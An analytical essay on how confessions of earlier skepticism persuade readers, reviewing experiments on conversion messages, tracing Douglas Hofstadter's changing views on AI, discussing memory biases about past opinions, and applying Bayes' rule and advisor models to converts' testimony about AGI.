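Lamont finds that people who attack belief also confess to having once believed, as believers' confessions of earlier doubt would lead us to expect. Couttie's (1988) book against the paranormal opens with an introduction called "The Reluctant Sceptic", in which Couttie recalls a youth spent gathering evidence to confound the scoffers. The psychologist Susan Blackmore wrote in 2000 that an out-of-body experience had launched her on a "crusade" against "closed-minded scientists", but that after a few years of careful experiments she had found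 only wishful thinking, self-deception, error and occasional fraud.

Debunkers who once believed in the paranormal expect people to call them narrow-minded, which is a more likely charge than gullibility, and they can answer that they once badly wanted telepathy to be real. Blackmore doesn't describe her out-of-body experience with the everyday scene-setting that Wooffitt found in believers' stories, because she isn't trying to persuade anyone that it was real. Another former believer, Hutchison (1991), admits to spending hours trying to move a ping-pong ball by thought, and blames a shortage of books and a lack of logic. As Lamont remarks, a believer would hardly describe their own reasoning so unkindly. A former believer can admit to poor reasoning because it has since improved.

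Writers who remain doubtful about AI can expect to be accused of disliking technology or not having tried it. Llewellyn mentions that he used to be an early adopter, and Read mentions that he uses AI for transcription. Neither is a convert, but these details make it harder to dismiss them as technophobes.

Writers can therefore use a confession of earlier doubt to argue either that telepathy exists or that it doesn't. Readers can learn from the confession which criticism worries the writer, but they can't tell from its form alone which side is right.

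### Does it work? Two experiments on telepathy

Stone (2013), in *An avowal of prior scepticism enhances the credibility of an account*, tested Wooffitt's idea. In her first experiment, participants read a first-person story that hinted at telepathy or precognition, then answered questions about the event and the narrator. Pacific Standard's *How to Make a Paranormal Event Seem Believable* describes the two stories. In one, the narrator thinks of an old friend and learns half an hour later that she is in hospital. In the other, the narrator dreams of a car accident and then prevents it. Each participant read that the narrator had previously been skeptical about the paranormal, uninterested in it, or a firm believer.

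The event is equally improbable whoever tells it, so this design isolates the effect of the narrator's stated earlier belief. Participants were more inclined to explain it by telepathy or precognition when the narrator was a former skeptic than when the narrator had always believed. They were undergraduates, fairly skeptical on average, and most still attributed the event to coincidence.

The gap between the skeptic and the believer may exist because doubt made one narrator more convincing or because belief made the other less so. The difference matters for people writing about AI, because their realistic alternative to confessing earlier doubt is usually to leave their past out, not to say "I have always been a believer". The narrator with no interest in the paranormal is a closer match for that alternative, so the gap between skeptic and believer probably overstates how much a confession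 would help them.

Stone also asked whether the narrator seemed gullible, the charge at the centre of Lamont's account. Participants found a believer more gullible than a skeptic if the narrator was a woman, but not if the narrator was a man. Perhaps they already thought of women as more inclined to believe in the paranormal, so a woman had more to gain from saying she was a skeptic. Lamont also finds this association between women and paranormal belief in the psychological literature. This is only one result, but if the confession also made the men's stories more convincing, it must have done so in some way other than protecting them from looking gullible.

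In the second experiment, Stone warned participants about the technique before they read the story. The result reversed, and participants leaned more towards the paranormal explanation when the narrator had been a believer. Stone suggests that people assume there is some truth in a confession of doubt unless something encourages them to see it as manipulative.

The warning did more than cancel the advantage. If the participants had just ignored the narrator's past, the skeptic and the believer would have done equally well. Instead, they seem to have held the confession against the narrator, or given the believer credit for candour. Neither reaction is obviously sensible, since knowing that some people use a phrase to persuade doesn't show that this narrator is using it dishonestly. A reader who has just learned about stake inoculation could make the same mistake with a sincere column about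 AI.

### A real convert on video

Stone's narrators and their experiences were inventions. A later experiment used a real speech by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had opposed genetically modified (GM) crops and told the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013 that he now supported them. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, showed extracts to a general sample of Americans. There were 727 adults, and each saw one of three videos:

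- In the *argument video* (90 seconds), Lynas gives four points in favour of GM crops. They need less insecticide, they bring farmers in developing countries billions of dollars, farmers want them enough to have pirated them into India and Brazil, and the technique is safer and more precise than conventional breeding.
- In the *short conversion video* (83 seconds), he says what he used to believe on each of these points, calls it a myth and gives his present view.
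- In the *long conversion video* (195 seconds), he also explains how he changed his mind. He realised that his campaign against GM crops was anti-science while his campaigning on climate change relied on science, and this sent him to the research.

Lyons and colleagues compared two explanations. A speaker who admits a mistake in public can lose friends, income and pride, so a convert may seem more trustworthy than someone who repeats what their side always says. Alternatively, the contrast between the old view and the new one may make the arguments seem stronger. After the video, participants answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it, and rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales.

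Both conversion videos raised the rating of the arguments by 0.28 points, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The speaker's credibility rose by 0.02 points with the short video and 0.13 with the long one, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that conversion stories persuade through the strength of the arguments rather than trust in the speaker.

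To get from ratings to attitudes, they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. The calculation multiplies two numbers. The first is how much the video changed the rating of the arguments, and the second is how much more favourable people were to GM food for each extra point they gave the arguments:

0.28 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15

This is the indirect effect through argument strength, and it was statistically significant for both videos. But a video can also affect attitudes in ways that don't pass through the ratings, and here the estimates of that remaining, direct effect are negative. Adding everything up from the published coefficients gives the total difference from the argument video:

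| Part of the effect on attitudes | Short conversion video | Long conversion video |
|---|---|---|
| Through argument strength | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| Through credibility | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Direct effect | −0.063 | −0.024 |
| Total | 0.084 | 0.129 |

The attitude scale has a standard deviation of 0.75, so the totals are small effects of about 0.11 and 0.17 standard deviations. Lyons and colleagues write that conversion messages "led to significantly more attitude change", but they print no significance test of the total. If they measured attitudes about as precisely as argument strength, relative to the spread of each measure, the totals are roughly 1.1 and 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, states without qualification that people who saw the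 conversion message had a more favourable attitude, which the published numbers suggest but don't establish.

For the long video, the researchers call the indirect effect through credibility non-significant. But the 95% confidence interval they print, 0.0023 to 0.0234, excludes zero, which by their own method would make the effect significant. A missing minus sign would explain this. When they adjust only for age and political party, the interval runs from −0.0008 to 0.0093 and includes zero. The discrepancy hardly matters to the comparison with argument strength, because the estimate for credibility is only about a twenty-fifth of the estimate for argument strength in the first analysis and a fifteenth in the second.

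A bigger worry is whether the video changed attitudes by making the arguments seem stronger. Participants stated their attitudes before rating the arguments, and someone who had just said that GM food was safe would naturally rate arguments for it highly. The questions also overlap. To measure argument strength, the researchers asked, among other things, whether the argument made participants feel confident about GM crops and how much they agreed with it, which is close to asking for their attitude again. One would expect a strong link between the two ratings even if people formed their attitude first and judged the arguments to match.

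The random assignment does support the narrower claim that hearing Lynas state and reject his old beliefs made his arguments seem stronger. That effect could be larger than measured, because just over half of the people who saw the argument video also said that Lynas had changed his mind, although nothing in that version was meant to tell them so. Perhaps they assumed that an environmentalist who favours GM crops must have changed sides.

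The long video did no better than the short one, and its two extra minutes about inconsistency and reading had no visible effect on how strong the arguments seemed. The indirect effect through perceived argument strength also did not depend on whether viewers were environmentalists, accepted climate science or deferred to scientists. People writing about AI often describe at length their earlier resistance and how they gave it up. If the Lynas result carries over, this account may make the piece more enjoyable without making it more persuasive, and a sentence or two on the old view would be enough.

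### Does the convert seem more trustworthy?

Earlier researchers found that converts gain trust. Lyons and colleagues summarise a 1973 experiment by Dutton on what he called the maverick effect. Speakers who had given up a comfortable position, apparently on principle, seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than speakers who delivered their organisation's usual line. Levine and Valle (1975) found that audiences thought better of a reformed alcoholic who spoke against alcohol than of a lifelong teetotaller who did the same.

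These results are compatible with the Lynas experiment because the studies made different comparisons. Dutton's audiences compared a maverick with a loyal member of an organisation, and Levine and Valle's compared a drinker who had stopped with someone who had never started. In the GM experiment, every viewer saw the same man, and all three title cards named his two books on climate change, so he may already have seemed credible enough. The estimate is also imprecise. The margin of error on the long video's 0.13-point gain in credibility extends to roughly 0.35, which is more than the gain in argument strength, so although Lyons and colleagues didn't find a gain in trust, they can't rule out a moderate one.

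A reformed alcoholic has long personal experience of what they warn against, which Lynas lacked. An audience might rate them highly for that experience rather than for having changed. Few AI converts have comparable experience. A person who doubted AI for five years doesn't necessarily know more about it than someone who used it enthusiastically for that long, and may well know less.

The maverick effect also depends on the audience thinking that the person gave up something by changing their mind. Hinton comes closest among the AI writers, since he resigned from Google and was warning about a technology he had helped create. Kurtz gave up very little when he became more worried about jobs. Some converts may even benefit, because a former skeptic with a dramatic story can attract readers whom a consistent skeptic can't. If sacrifice is what matters, audiences who notice this should be less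 impressed.

Reich and Tormala (2013) offer a more general account of people who contradict themselves. When a speaker unexpectedly reverses their position, the audience looks for a reason. If they decide that the speaker has gathered new information or thought harder, the reversal makes the speaker more persuasive. Lyons and colleagues tested this as well, by asking participants whether Lynas seemed thoughtful, whether he had gathered new information and whether other people had manipulated him. They found no indirect effect on attitudes through these judgments. But answers to the three questions weren't strongly correlated, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

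This account predicts that the trigger matters, because it is the writer's explanation for changing their mind. Knuth's is a good one, since Claude solved his open problem. Finlay says a chatbot frightened him, which is less flattering, and on Reich and Tormala's view it should help his argument less.

### Perhaps answering objections is enough

A convert who describes their old view usually gives the reasons for it and then explains why those reasons fail. This makes the story a *two-sided message*, one that states the opposing view and answers it. Lyons and colleagues cite several reviews of research on such messages, including O'Keefe's (1999) meta-analysis of many experiments. From these reviews, they conclude that these messages seem stronger, provoke fewer counterarguments and persuade better than one-sided messages.

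Rebuttal alone might therefore account for the result with Lynas. He gives only his present view in the argument video, but in both conversion videos he states four objections and rejects them. Viewers may have responded to hearing the objections answered, and might have responded equally if he had attributed them to other people, but the experiment had no video that tested this. In the Annenberg press release, Lyons credits the "two-sided nature" of the message.

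If this explanation is right, AI writers can get most of the benefit without having changed their minds. Shumer never says he was a skeptic, but he concedes his readers' old doubts about ChatGPT and answers them. Kurtz says he was a skeptic but answers few of his old objections. For example, he recalls that planes didn't eliminate trains and buses, but never explains why that comparison now fails. Shumer's essay is therefore the better example of a two-sided message, even though Kurtz's column is the more complete confession.

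### Vaccine hesitancy and the matching convert

Only 19% of the people who watched Lynas thought GM crops were a very or extremely important issue, and only 8% claimed to know a lot about them. Research on COVID-19 vaccines comes closer to studying an audience with real doubts.

Conlin, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Facing the Strain*, compared conversion messages with one-sided messages in favour of vaccination. They ran the study in late 2020 and early 2021, when vaccines were getting emergency approval but most Americans couldn't yet get one. According to Medical Xpress' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* (2022), participants in the conversion groups read about Jamie, who had been hesitant until a brother-in-law, a doctor, assured Jamie that the shots were safe and effective. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before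 and after reading.

Among people who were initially very hesitant, the conversion messages improved attitudes and made people more willing to get vaccinated. Here the messages improved attitudes by making the source seem more credible, an explanation that Lyons and colleagues had rejected. Among people with little hesitancy, the effect instead involved counterarguing (looking for flaws in a message or disagreeing with it). Conlin's explanation is that the story has to match the audience's state of mind. Very hesitant readers could recognise themselves in Jamie, but the others presumably could not, and the doubts they didn't share may have given them something to argue with.

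*Re-Routing Persuasion* (Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment, which recruited only unvaccinated adults. The University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* describes the design. In the conversion messages, someone who had resisted vaccination changed their mind after catching COVID-19. In the others, someone who had caught it said they had always intended to get vaccinated. Because both kinds of narrator had been ill, illness alone couldn't explain a difference between the messages' effects.

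The conversion messages again produced better attitudes, but they did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. Perceived similarity to the narrator accounted for part of the effect, but argument strength on its own did not. In the statistical model the researchers finally accepted, participants who saw the narrator as similar to themselves found the argument stronger, then felt better about the vaccine, and then became less resistant. This indirect effect on resistance wasn't significant for people with low general hesitancy.

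A chain with that many links deserves some caution. The researchers randomly assigned the messages, but not people's feelings of similarity or judgements about the argument, so the order of the links comes partly from theory. The simpler finding, that attitudes improved while resistance to the vaccine itself didn't directly fall, is more secure. Similarly, a column about AI could improve a reader's opinion of the technology without changing what they do.

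Research on religious testimony also suggests that credibility depends heavily on the listener. *What Makes for Credible Religious Testimony?* (Farias Martelli, 2025) reports four studies of why people believe some accounts of religious experience and not others. Similarity to the listener's own experience and the listener's belief in the supernatural both predicted how credible a story seemed. Listeners also found storytellers more credible when they seemed honest, especially if the listeners were very religious.

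Sharing a writer's experience is not quite the same as sharing their doubts, and the two could draw readers to different writers on AI. A skeptic who thinks chatbots are unreliable may identify with Kurtz, who disliked their false statements and bad maths. Someone who has just seen a chatbot do their own work surprisingly well may identify more with Roose, whether or not they ever dismissed the technology.

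### Telling the explanations apart

These experiments point to argument strength, credibility or similarity, depending on the audience and what the researchers measured. Quite possibly, all three play some part. The question still matters for anyone judging the AI stories, because being swayed by a good answer to an objection is very different from being swayed by a sense that the writer is like oneself.

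An experiment with four versions of the same article would help explain why the confession persuades readers. The first would argue that AGI is near without mentioning objections. The second would add some common objections, attribute them to other people and answer them. The third would contain the same objections and answers, but the author would present the objections as ones they used to hold. In the fourth, the author would say "I used to be a skeptic" and go straight to the argument.

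Comparing the second version with the first would measure the effect of answering objections, and comparing the third with the second would measure what the confession adds. The fourth would show whether the confession alone does anything. Lyons and colleagues essentially compared the third with the first, so they couldn't separate the effect of the confession from that of the answers. Stone tested something like the fourth.

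If the confession did turn out to help, researchers would still need to know why. The explanations make different predictions:

| How the confession might work | When it should help most |
|---|---|
| It protects the writer from seeming gullible | The claim sounds far-fetched, or readers already suspect the writer of being credulous |
| It shows that the writer paid a price for changing sides | Readers know what the writer lost, and can see no profit in the change |
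| It makes readers examine the arguments more closely | The arguments are good |
| It makes the writer seem similar to the reader | The writer's old reasons are the ones the reader still holds |

The third row offers perhaps the most useful test. Lyons and colleagues think that a surprising change of side makes people think harder about the arguments, and they expect attitudes formed this way to last longer, although they didn't follow up with participants. But people who think harder should also notice bad arguments more often, so a confession should help a strong case and damage a weak one. If it helped both equally, readers would be treating it as a reason to trust the writer rather than a prompt to think. In the GM experiment, Lynas made the same four points in every video, so a higher rating could have come from closer attention or just from a favourable impression.

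A warning like Stone's would be worth adding to all four versions. Telling readers that writers use past skepticism to gain credibility should make the confession less persuasive, and may turn it into a disadvantage. The warning should have little effect on the answers. If a writer has explained why newer models no longer make a certain kind of mistake, that explanation is just as good after the reader learns why the writer began with the mistake.

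## Were the converts really skeptics?

Readers of a conversion story usually have only the writer's word for the earlier doubt, even though the doubt is part of the argument. If the writer was already half convinced, or had never thought much about AI, the change of mind is weaker evidence than it seems. Writers also have some reason to remember their doubt as firm, because firm doubt better protects them from the suspicion that they were biased toward their conclusion, a defense known as stake inoculation.

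Douglas Hofstadter is a good person to check because he has written about AI since the 1970s, and because someone who heard him speak privately wrote down what he said.

### What Hofstadter said, and when

Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from parts that have none. He has always held that a machine could have a mind in principle. He also guessed in the book that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997.

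In May 2014 Douglas Hofstadter spoke to about 20 engineers at Google and told them he was "terrified". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, was there and described the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. He had been wrong about chess, and then a music program called EMI had written a mazurka that many of the staff at a leading music school took for real Chopin. Mitchell writes that he feared creativity, emotion and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce. He was "very skeptical" of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that self-improving AI would soon overtake people, but he also thought "maybe they're right", in which case "we'll be completely caught off guard".

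Mitchell's account is fairly strong evidence. She published it four years before anyone said that Hofstadter had changed his mind, so she can't have been fitting it to that story, and she doesn't share his fear. The one complication is that most of the quotations come from an interview she did with him after he spoke to the engineers, though she says they match what he told them.

His public writing was much more dismissive. In January 2018 he published an essay in The Atlantic. According to Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), its subtitle said that "simple tests" showed the program was "a long way from real understanding". The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reproduces one of the tests, a remark about a couple who own his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner,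 so "sa voiture" can mean either "his car" or "her car", and a word-for-word translation loses the point. In another passage, quoted in Visual Thesaurus' *Machine Translation Dreams*, he says a serious artist doesn't start from "a kitschy piece of error-ridden bilgewater" and patch it up.

In June 2022 Hofstadter turned to GPT-3, one of the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, describes the nonsense questions he and a colleague, David Bender, asked it. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, the model had no idea that it had no idea. Yet he began the same essay by saying that recent AI was astonishing and that he had never expected to see such things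 in his lifetime. He put machine consciousness "at least decades away", then asked readers not to hold him to it, since the world was changing faster than he had expected.

A year later, in a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023, he said that his belief system was collapsing and that humanity might soon be "left in the dust". The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes his answer about timing: "some part of me says 5 years, some part of me says 20 years". He said that progress had "completely caught me off guard", almost word for word what he had told Mitchell might happen. He also said that certain systems had started to give him pause perhaps 20 years earlier, so he was describing a gradual change that had recently sped up.

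Within days The Atlantic published another of Douglas Hofstadter's essays, a scathing response to GPT-4's explanation, written in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to The Decoder, he called the explanation "a travesty from top to bottom" and was baffled that insightful friends let such systems do intellectual work for them. In *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, the blogger kwnorton quotes the same essay, in which he finds the systems "repellent and threatening to humanity".

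### How Brooks told it

David Brooks made Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind famous in a New York Times column on 13 July 2023, after being startled by a newsletter headline, "Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & A.I. Risk". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), had drawn attention to the interview with Hofstadter under the same headline, with a question mark added. The post also points out that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

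Brooks wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems had "radically altered" Hofstadter's thinking in the five years since 2018. Hofstadter goes from dismissive to frightened if the story starts in 2018, but he was already frightened in 2014.

He did change his mind about some things, though, and the dated statements show which.

| Question | Before 2023 | From June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine think in principle? | Yes | Yes |
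| How soon might machines match or overtake people? | Probably not soon, though he feared he might be wrong; consciousness at least decades away | Perhaps five years, perhaps 20, and he doesn't know |
| Could a network that passes signals in only one direction produce deep thinking? | No | Apparently it can |
| Do current systems understand anything? | No | Sometimes yes, sometimes no |
| Would he welcome a machine that matched people? | No | No |

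The fourth row is the least clear. Hofstadter told Brooks by phone that AI could now find the essence of a situation by analogy, a kind of thinking it hadn't managed reliably two years before, and that people would have to grant it "some degree of consciousness". In his Atlantic essay that month, he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed". It is hard to see how something can chat randomly and also think, though he could consistently fear what AI will become and despise what it writes now. He may have written the essay some time before it appeared, but more likely he hadn't made up his mind, because he has gone back and forth since.

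He told a reader in a letter that chatbots' talk about their own consciousness struck him as "empty and flat", with nothing in it resembling genuine thinking. *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (Marcus, 2025) published the letter with his permission. In a May 2026 paper in a Royal Society journal, quoted by kwnorton, he admitted "to my enormous dismay and shock" that language models could do something like pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people can't tell it from a human. He suspected that a machine with a real self might exist "perhaps even by 2033". But the models' sillier blunders, such as a proposal to balance a full glass of water on a marshmallow, revived his doubt that they have concepts at all, and he wrote that "having this doubt is a huge relief to me".

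His verdicts in 2022 and 2023 differ partly because the machines had changed. In 2022 he was judging GPT-3, and in 2023 GPT-4, which was much better. He could think both verdicts correct, but his forecast, or at least his confidence in it, failed.

A fairly small change in his confidence could explain much of the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2014 he saw a 30% chance that machines would overtake people within a few decades, and by 2023 he saw a 60% chance. He could have been honest both in his earlier essays about why the machines were shallow and in his later interview about the end of human pre-eminence. Anyone who read only his published work would see a reversal, because an essayist mostly argues for the side he favours.

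Brooks described his own change of mind more carefully than Hofstadter's. He wrote that Hofstadter "has not fully converted me" and that he still saw AI systems as inanimate tools that piggyback on human thought, though he believed this "a lot less fervently than I did last week".

### How an honest person gets it wrong

Few writers have a record as long as Hofstadter's. Most have to rely on memory, and psychologists have found that people remember their own past opinions badly even when they try to be accurate.

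In *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, Jeremy Dean describes an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their views on several social issues, including whether bussing children to different schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students came back to discuss bussing, with supporters in one group and opponents in another. The researchers had planted someone in each group with strong arguments for the other side. These arguments changed both groups' minds. The researchers then asked the students what they had originally thought.

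The former opponents of bussing remembered having been much more favourable to it than they had been, and the former supporters remembered having been against it. A control group that didn't join a discussion recalled its earlier views correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. The students also said that the discussion hadn't really changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them. Dean suggests that they checked what they thought now and assumed they had always thought it. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, notes the same tendency in an earlier experiment from 1970.

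People who make this mistake don't write conversion stories, because they don't know they have converted. Some of those who now say they saw AI coming years ago were probably doubters at the time.

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross describe the opposite mistake. They took students who wanted to improve their study skills and randomly assigned them to a course or a waiting list. All the students rated their skills at the start, then tried to recall those ratings when the course ended. Those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while those on the waiting list showed no consistent error. The course didn't improve anyone's grades, but the students who took it reported more improvement than the others did. Remembering their earlier skills as worse made that improvement easier to believe in.

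The difference between the two experiments seems to be what people expected. According to the research review in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, people who assume they are stable exaggerate how similar their past was to their present, and people who think they should have changed exaggerate the difference. The students on the course expected to improve, while those discussing bussing had no idea that anyone was trying to persuade them.

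Someone writing about how AI changed their mind already believes they have changed, so they are closer to the students on the course. If their credence that AGI was near rose from 15% to 40%, they might sincerely remember starting at 3%. Sociologists use the term "biographical reconstruction" for a more thorough version of this, and treat it as a mark of religious converts.

This is an extrapolation, since study skills aren't opinions, and the error doesn't always run in that direction. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* reports on 335 people who rated themselves on 35 competencies before taking medical training courses, then rated their starting level again afterwards. The two ratings differed significantly for 23 competencies. For 22 of these competencies, people rated their starting level higher in retrospect than they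 had at the time, which made their improvement look smaller. In *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, by contrast, people who had had hernia or gallbladder operations seemed to improve more when researchers relied on their recollection of how they felt before surgery than when researchers compared ratings made before and after.

The medical trainees may not have misremembered anything. They were judging their earlier selves again, and perhaps the course had taught them that their first rating was too harsh. A similar change in standards can make someone a skeptic in retrospect. In 2016, a computer scientist who expected AGI around 2060 held an ordinary view, and some colleagues would have thought it rash. Ten years later, the same forecast sounds skeptical. That scientist can say "I was a skeptic" while remembering the forecast correctly, because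 the usual opinion has changed.

### Four kinds of former skeptic

When a writer claims to have doubted, there are at least four possibilities.

| Case | The writer's earlier view | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Documented doubt | They thought the strong claims about AI were wrong | Dated articles, forecasts or bets; replies from people who disagreed at the time |
| Indifference retold as doubt | They had no real view | Years of writing on related subjects that barely mention AI; remarks that it was boring, not that it would fail |
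| Mixed views retold as doubt | They doubted some claims and accepted others, or wavered | Earlier statements on both sides, including private ones |
| Invented doubt | They already believed | Clear earlier statements of belief, and no sign of doubt between those and the "conversion" |

Replies from opponents are particularly useful, because someone arguing with a skeptic in 2018 had no reason to help that skeptic tell a better story in 2023. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agrees with much of Hofstadter's criticism of Google Translate but says that he "goes badly wrong" in places and that he had said very similar things about AI before. After his Economist essay, a LessWrong page called *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* carried the objection that GPT-3 could admit ignorance if the prompt told it to be truthful. So his doubts about the systems of the day were real. His views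 on the future belong in the third row, and mostly other people presented them as a simple reversal.

The earlier doubt must also concern the claim the person later came to believe. Knuth's 2023 exam records doubts about ChatGPT's answers, not about when AGI would arrive. Kurtz's October 2025 column expresses calm about jobs, but not about catastrophe.

Even witnesses can confuse indifference with doubt. In the forum discussion *Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind about A.I*, a former student recalls that nearly half a century earlier Hofstadter was "very unenthusiastic" about AI and would say "It just doesn't interest me". The student also remembers him expressing doubt, saying that AI was unlikely ever to do one thing or another. Neither the indifference nor the doubt fits well with Mitchell's account, in which Hofstadter found AI an exciting prospect when he began working on it in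 the 1970s. The student was writing after reading about Hofstadter's "shocking change of mind", which could have influenced the student's memory.

A person who never thought about AI hasn't rejected any arguments for it, so their new belief may be just a first impression. The narrator in the Deccan Herald who assumed that AI would pass him by is a harmless example. His story would mislead readers if he claimed to have weighed the case against AI for years before rejecting it.

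Invented doubt is the hardest kind to prove. Most people who doubted AI in 2019 never wrote it down, so a missing record proves little, although it is stronger evidence against a columnist who covered technology every week. Even an enthusiastic old article doesn't show that the writer is lying, because they may have misremembered or may have doubted a different claim. When the physicist Richard Muller called himself a converted skeptic on climate change, critics disputed whether he had ever been one, and much of the argument depended on what "skeptic" meant.

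Public writing has limits as evidence. Based on his essays alone, Hofstadter would belong in the first row. We know about his earlier alarm because Mitchell happened to be at the meeting and later described it in a book.

### Does a tidied story matter?

One could reply that none of this affects the argument. Claude's solution to Knuth's problem is correct whatever Knuth thought of chatbots in 2023. Hofstadter argued to Brooks that if a machine reliably solves intellectual problems, people need a reason to deny that it is thinking. The strength of that challenge doesn't depend on who makes it, and Brooks tried to answer it on its merits by arguing that the machines lack human experience.

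The reply is right about arguments that readers can check for themselves, which is a reason to prefer writers who give them. It works less well when readers are persuaded by the writer's biography. Brooks admitted that when technology executives told him human-level AI was coming, he silently thought they didn't understand the human mind. Hofstadter, he wrote, did understand it and was a humanist who revered it, "so his words carry weight". Brooks changed his view a good deal in a week, and the challenge about thinking wasn't new in 2023, so much of what moved him must have been that Hofstadter now found it frightening.

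Including the 2014 meeting makes Hofstadter's change of mind look smaller and slower, so it is weaker evidence that something dramatic happened in 2023. But it also strengthens the part of the story that Brooks relied on, because Mitchell's account shows that long before ChatGPT, Hofstadter didn't want machines to match people. In 2026 he was still relieved whenever they failed. Wanting something to be false doesn't fully protect against error, since frightened people sometimes see what they fear everywhere. Still, his dread is better documented than his doubt, and it gives readers more reason to think he didn't reach his conclusion because he liked it.

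## How much should a convert's testimony move a reader?

Brooks changed his view of AI a good deal in a week, largely because Hofstadter had changed his. Readers can work out how big such a change should be with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a degree of belief in light of evidence. The answer depends less on how dramatic Hofstadter's conversion was than on how likely it would have been if AGI were not near.

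### One converted skeptic

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To turn odds back into a credence, divide them by one plus themselves.

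Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader gives near-term AGI a 20% chance and follows a skeptical columnist. The columnist has a 30% chance of converting this year if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it isn't, since an impressive demonstration or a persuasive friend could still change the columnist's mind. The likelihood ratio of a conversion is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. If the columnist converts, the reader's odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a credence of about 43%.

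The reader also follows an enthusiast who has said every year for a decade that AGI is near. The enthusiast would say so with probability 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.90 if it isn't, so hearing the claim again raises the reader's estimate that it is true to only about 21%.

| What the writer does | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
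| Skeptic converts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 43% |
| Skeptic stays a skeptic | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Enthusiast says it again | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Enthusiast recants | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11% |

Readers easily forget the second row. By the reader's own numbers, there is an 86% chance that the columnist won't convert this year, in which case the reader should become slightly more doubtful that AGI is near. Someone who raises their estimate after each conversion but never lowers it when a skeptic holds firm will drift towards belief whether or not AGI is near.

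The ratio doesn't depend on how stubborn the skeptic is. A columnist with a 0.03 chance of converting if AGI is near and a 0.01 chance if it isn't also gives a ratio of 3. Kurtz's remark that he rarely changes his mind means that both probabilities are low, but the ratio depends on how much lower one is than the other. If believing in AGI becomes fashionable among columnists, the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.25, and a conversion would move the reader only to 23%.

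### Why a biased adviser can be useful

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational decision maker should prefer biased advice to neutral advice, even if it is no easier to get and they don't enjoy hearing it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this to foreign policy. If an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, as when a hawkish general opposes an invasion, the leader learns something about its dangers that a neutral adviser couldn't have told them.

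Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert with a simple model. A policy maker must decide whether to go ahead with a project. Its value to her is p + ε, where p is her own leaning towards it and ε is unknown to her and equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t. If she drops the project, she gets zero. An adviser knows ε but has their own leaning, a, and can only say yes or no. The adviser says yes if a + ε is positive.

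Suppose t is 10 and p is 2, again invented numbers. With no adviser, she goes ahead and gets 2 on average. Four possible advisers would give these results:

| Adviser's leaning (a) | How often the adviser says no | What the policy maker does after a no | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (strongly against) | 90% | Ignores it | 2.0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | Drops the project | 3.5 |
| 2 (same as hers) | 40% | Drops the project | 3.6 |
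| 8 (strongly in favour) | 10% | Drops the project | 2.7 |

She ignores the adviser who is strongly against the project because that adviser would say no to almost anything. After a no from the adviser who is strongly in favour, she expects the project to be worth −7 to her, compared with −3 after a no from the neutral adviser. But the adviser who is strongly in favour also says yes to many projects she would rather drop. Letterie and Swank prove that her best adviser is the one whose leaning matches her own, although the neutral adviser is almost as good in this example.

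Under the model, a reader who doubts that AGI is near does better to follow a fellow doubter whom good evidence could move than a diehard who would convert only when the matter was already obvious, even though the diehard's conversion might be more startling. A reader who already believes should pay attention to believers who might change their minds.

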